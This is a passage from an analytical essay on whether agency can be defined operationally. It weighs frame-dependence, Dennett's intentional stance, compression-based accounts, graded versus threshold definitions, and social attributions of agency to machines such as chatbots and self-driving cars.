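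Goals are hard to define operationally because every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem can be stated exactly in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, before they can credit a system with a meaningful goal.

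The last element is adaptation, and the researcher again has to decide which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to the same input.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments "arbitrary", which is stronger than their argument supports. There may be several reasonable ways to draw a boundary around a person with a stick, but that doesn't make every boundary reasonable. Their argument about goals also confuses a lack of evidence with dependence on a frame. Behaviour in one setting fits many goals, but a researcher who changes the setting can rule some of them out, as with the mouse and the cheese. Abel and colleagues mention that behaviour leaves the reward open "without intervention", but they don't consider how far intervention would weaken their case. Their argument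 about boundaries is much stronger, because no experiment on the stick will show whether it is part of the person. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

### The intentional stance

If there are many possible frames, researchers need a way to pick one. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's work could provide it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do: calculate from its physics, reason from what its designer built it to do, or assume it has beliefs and desires and will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this last strategy, the intentional stance, predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

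Dennett denied that this makes agency depend only on the observer. He imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But if they don't see that he could have placed the same order with many other movements, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, develops the idea in terms of compression, meaning a shorter description of the same behaviour. The courier, for example, took any of 252 shortest routes to one door, each with ten turns. Recording every turn separately takes 1,000 bits for 100 deliveries. An observer who knows the destination only needs to specify which of the 252 routes the courier took, at 7.98 bits a trip. Stating the destination once, out of 11 possible corners, adds 3.5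 bits, for a total of about 801. This code saves almost nothing for the wanderer, who ends up at a different corner from one trip to the next. Anyone who uses it on these logs will get the same figures. But the saving alone doesn't establish agency, because the log of a clock compresses even better.

Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze, withdraws from dead ends and keeps the shortest route between food sources. A control theorist models it as a network of tubes, each pushing the density of its contents towards a set value. A developmental biologist sees regions of the cell pursuing local goals and coordinating through chemical signals. A computer scientist sees a search algorithm that happens to be running in a slime mould. A cognitive scientist, finding no memory or representation of a goal, would probably deny that it is an agent.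 Hallgren concludes that these descriptions are compression strategies suited to different purposes, and that none of them identifies an inherent property.

His own account gives a reason to doubt this. In it, the cognitive scientist expects the slime mould to learn nothing from experience, while the biologist expects it to adapt to new challenges. These expectations conflict, and experiments can help show which is right. In 2016 Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour reported that slime moulds learn to ignore a bitter but harmless substance on the way to food, which counts against the view that they only react to the present moment. Different fields may well need different models, but some of the differences are factual disagreements about what the organism can do.

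### Can a property be relative and still objective?

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence in a footnote. If agency depends on the observer's frame, they argue, it is a property of the perspective and not an objective feature of the system. They also object to inferring agency from outward behaviour alone, because this treats behaviour as the mark of agency. That makes the argument circular, and a good mimic counts as an agent whatever is going on inside it. They add that a system may have a capacity that its behaviour doesn't show. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, but we still think she would have won with better ones.

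The charge of circularity is fair only against accounts that treat behaviour as both the evidence for agency and its definition. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever isn't reasoning in a circle, because she can be wrong and a blood test may show it. Hafez and colleagues do treat behaviour as both, so on their account nothing beyond the log of S, A and S' could show a verdict to be mistaken.

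Kagan and colleagues' objection to frame-dependence is weaker, because a property can be relative and still be objective. Suppose a passenger walks towards the back of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves forward at 30. He is moving backwards at 1 relative to the train and forwards at 29 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, because everyone who measures correctly in a given frame gets the same result. In the same way, choice and effect have definite values once a researcher has fixed S, A, S' and the time step. Kagan and colleagues need the same defence for the classes they propose, since whether a system's rule changes depends on how one writes the equations.

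Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by adding or subtracting the speed of the train, but no such rule exists for interfaces. Merging states in S can never lower choice, but it can raise or lower effect. When the barometer's log leaves out the air pressure, effect rises from zero to 0.53 bits. When the coin toggle's log leaves out the lamp's earlier setting, effect falls from one bit to zero. Physicists also know which facts are the same in every frame, such as whether the passenger bumps into the door. Nobody has identified a comparable fact about agency that is the same under all reasonable interfaces. Until someone does, the claim that a model is an agent is incomplete unless it specifies the interface, just as a velocity is incomplete without a frame.

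Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a frame in the system itself. They distinguish the variables an observer uses to describe a system from those the system forms by compressing its own fine detail and uses to guide what it does next. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. Temperature is a variable for the bacterium, whether or not a biologist records it. In their view, the apparent goal of a simple vehicle that moves toward a lamp because its light sensors are wired to its motors exists only in the observer's model.

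This would help with some interfaces. If a thermostat responds to tenths of a degree, S should include tenths of a degree. But this approach also seems to put the random seed in S, because the seed makes a difference to which token the software draws. List's rule, that S should contain what the best explanation of the behaviour includes, leaves the seed out. Two principled ways of choosing a frame therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a language model has choice.

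### A sharp line or a matter of degree?

Operational definitions usually give a yes or no answer, which Symons and Abumusab think is the wrong kind. They object to threshold definitions, which use necessary and sufficient conditions to divide everything into agents and non-agents. Philosophers have often based these conditions on healthy adult humans, and then had trouble classifying infants, chimpanzees and some people with disabilities. Symons and Abumusab also argue that a single dividing line makes practical questions harder to answer.

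Their main example is a crash in which a car was driving itself. To apportion blame among the driver, the manufacturer and the programmers, investigators need to know which decisions the car made, how well it could make them on that road, and whether a person could have stepped in. Deciding whether the car is an agent would not answer these questions. An anti-lock brake adjusts the pressure on each wheel faster than any driver could consciously react, so nobody can blame the driver for a particular adjustment. A self-driving car may drive well on an empty motorway and badly in a crowded city. It may also steer precisely but fail to predict how far onto the pavement local drivers will go to let an ambulance pass.

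Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the usual thresholds for agency are modelled too closely on humans, but they defend having a threshold. They say we treat agents differently in kind from things that merely resemble agents. We rely on a machine, whereas we may trust an agent to act unsupervised. On their view, if a language model only has some agent-like qualities, we should keep fail-safes in place and check its output. This is a good reason to care about the distinction, but it doesn't require the same threshold for every purpose. Letting a model run a hospital ward requires stronger evidence than letting it book a train ticket. Fail-safes also make sense for many agents, including people.

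The three conditions are an odd mixture of the two approaches. Hafez and colleagues measure graded quantities, in bits, but then ask only whether each differs from zero. The sizes of these quantities would not give a sensible scale of agency, because the aimless wanderer scores higher than the courier on both choice and effect. Dung's five dimensions give a better scale, since goal-directedness and planning at least rise with abilities that people associate with agents.

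Graded accounts also face disagreement about frames. Symons and Abumusab apply the three enactive conditions to chatbots at the level of conversation. They conclude that chatbots are minimal social agents because a chatbot is a distinguishable party to the conversation, shapes the exchange, and follows norms, such as the 23 built-in rules of a chatbot called Sparrow. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions and conclude the opposite. Some of the difference comes from the level of description. The rest comes from a dispute over whether norms have to be the system's own, which fixing a frame won't resolve.

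### When people treat a machine as an agent

Some social scientists think the search for the right measurement of agency is misguided. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people give one another and sometimes give to machines, rather than a property of a system. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a quantity anyone can measure. Researchers can instead study when people attribute it. Samoan grammar, for instance, can mark the person who brings an event about, which gives anthropologists evidence of whom speakers regard as responsible. Timaite and Castelle also report a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff, in which questionnaires showed that some users of language-model chatbots regarded them as agents and others didn't.

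Wong (2025) complains that academic authors give reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but seldom ask whether such systems could be agents. IVADO's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, notes that people credit AI with "decisions", "choices" and even "intentions" in public and sometimes scientific discussion. It calls for clearer terms.

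Attributions of agency are also easy to manipulate. Symons and Abumusab give common sense little weight because they expect companies to build products that exploit the cues people use to recognise one another. Timaite and Castelle are more concerned about blame, since a company can more easily present a harmful output as something its model did if the public regards the model as an agent.

That concern is reasonable, but it is in some tension with the idea that agency is only a status. If it were, a company that persuaded everyone its chatbot was an agent would have made it one, and nobody could say the public had been fooled. The social account works better for accountability than for agency. A society could decide who answers for a model's actions, much as an authority decides who holds a driving licence, but the authority's decision doesn't determine whether the licence holder can drive.

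### Four tests for a definition

Temperature is a clear example of a successful operational definition. Thermometers rank boiling water above ice, as they should. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give nearly the same readings after calibration, so it matters little which one we use. We can also use the readings to predict something new, such as which way heat will flow when two objects touch. A definition of agency should meet similar standards, and if it has several conditions, each should rule out some systems that the others don't.

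1. *Does it give the right answers in clear cases?* The three conditions count the coin toggle, the barometer and a steady tremor as agents, and exclude a chess program that always plays its best move.
2. *Are its conditions distinct?* In a stationary loop, the three conditions reduce to one.
3. *Does its verdict survive reasonable redescription?* The verdict on one language model can change when S includes the random seed, when S' includes the whole log, or when the context fills up.
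4. *Does it predict anything useful?* The monitor caught about twice as many disturbances to the runner as one based on reward, but its alarms do not depend on whether the runner counts as an agent.

Hafez and colleagues could dispute the first result by saying that science sometimes overturns clear cases, as when biologists rightly corrected the belief that whales are fish. But anyone who learns that a whale is a mammal can infer that it has lungs, is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk. Classifying a coin wired to a light switch as an agent would let us infer only that it met the three conditions.
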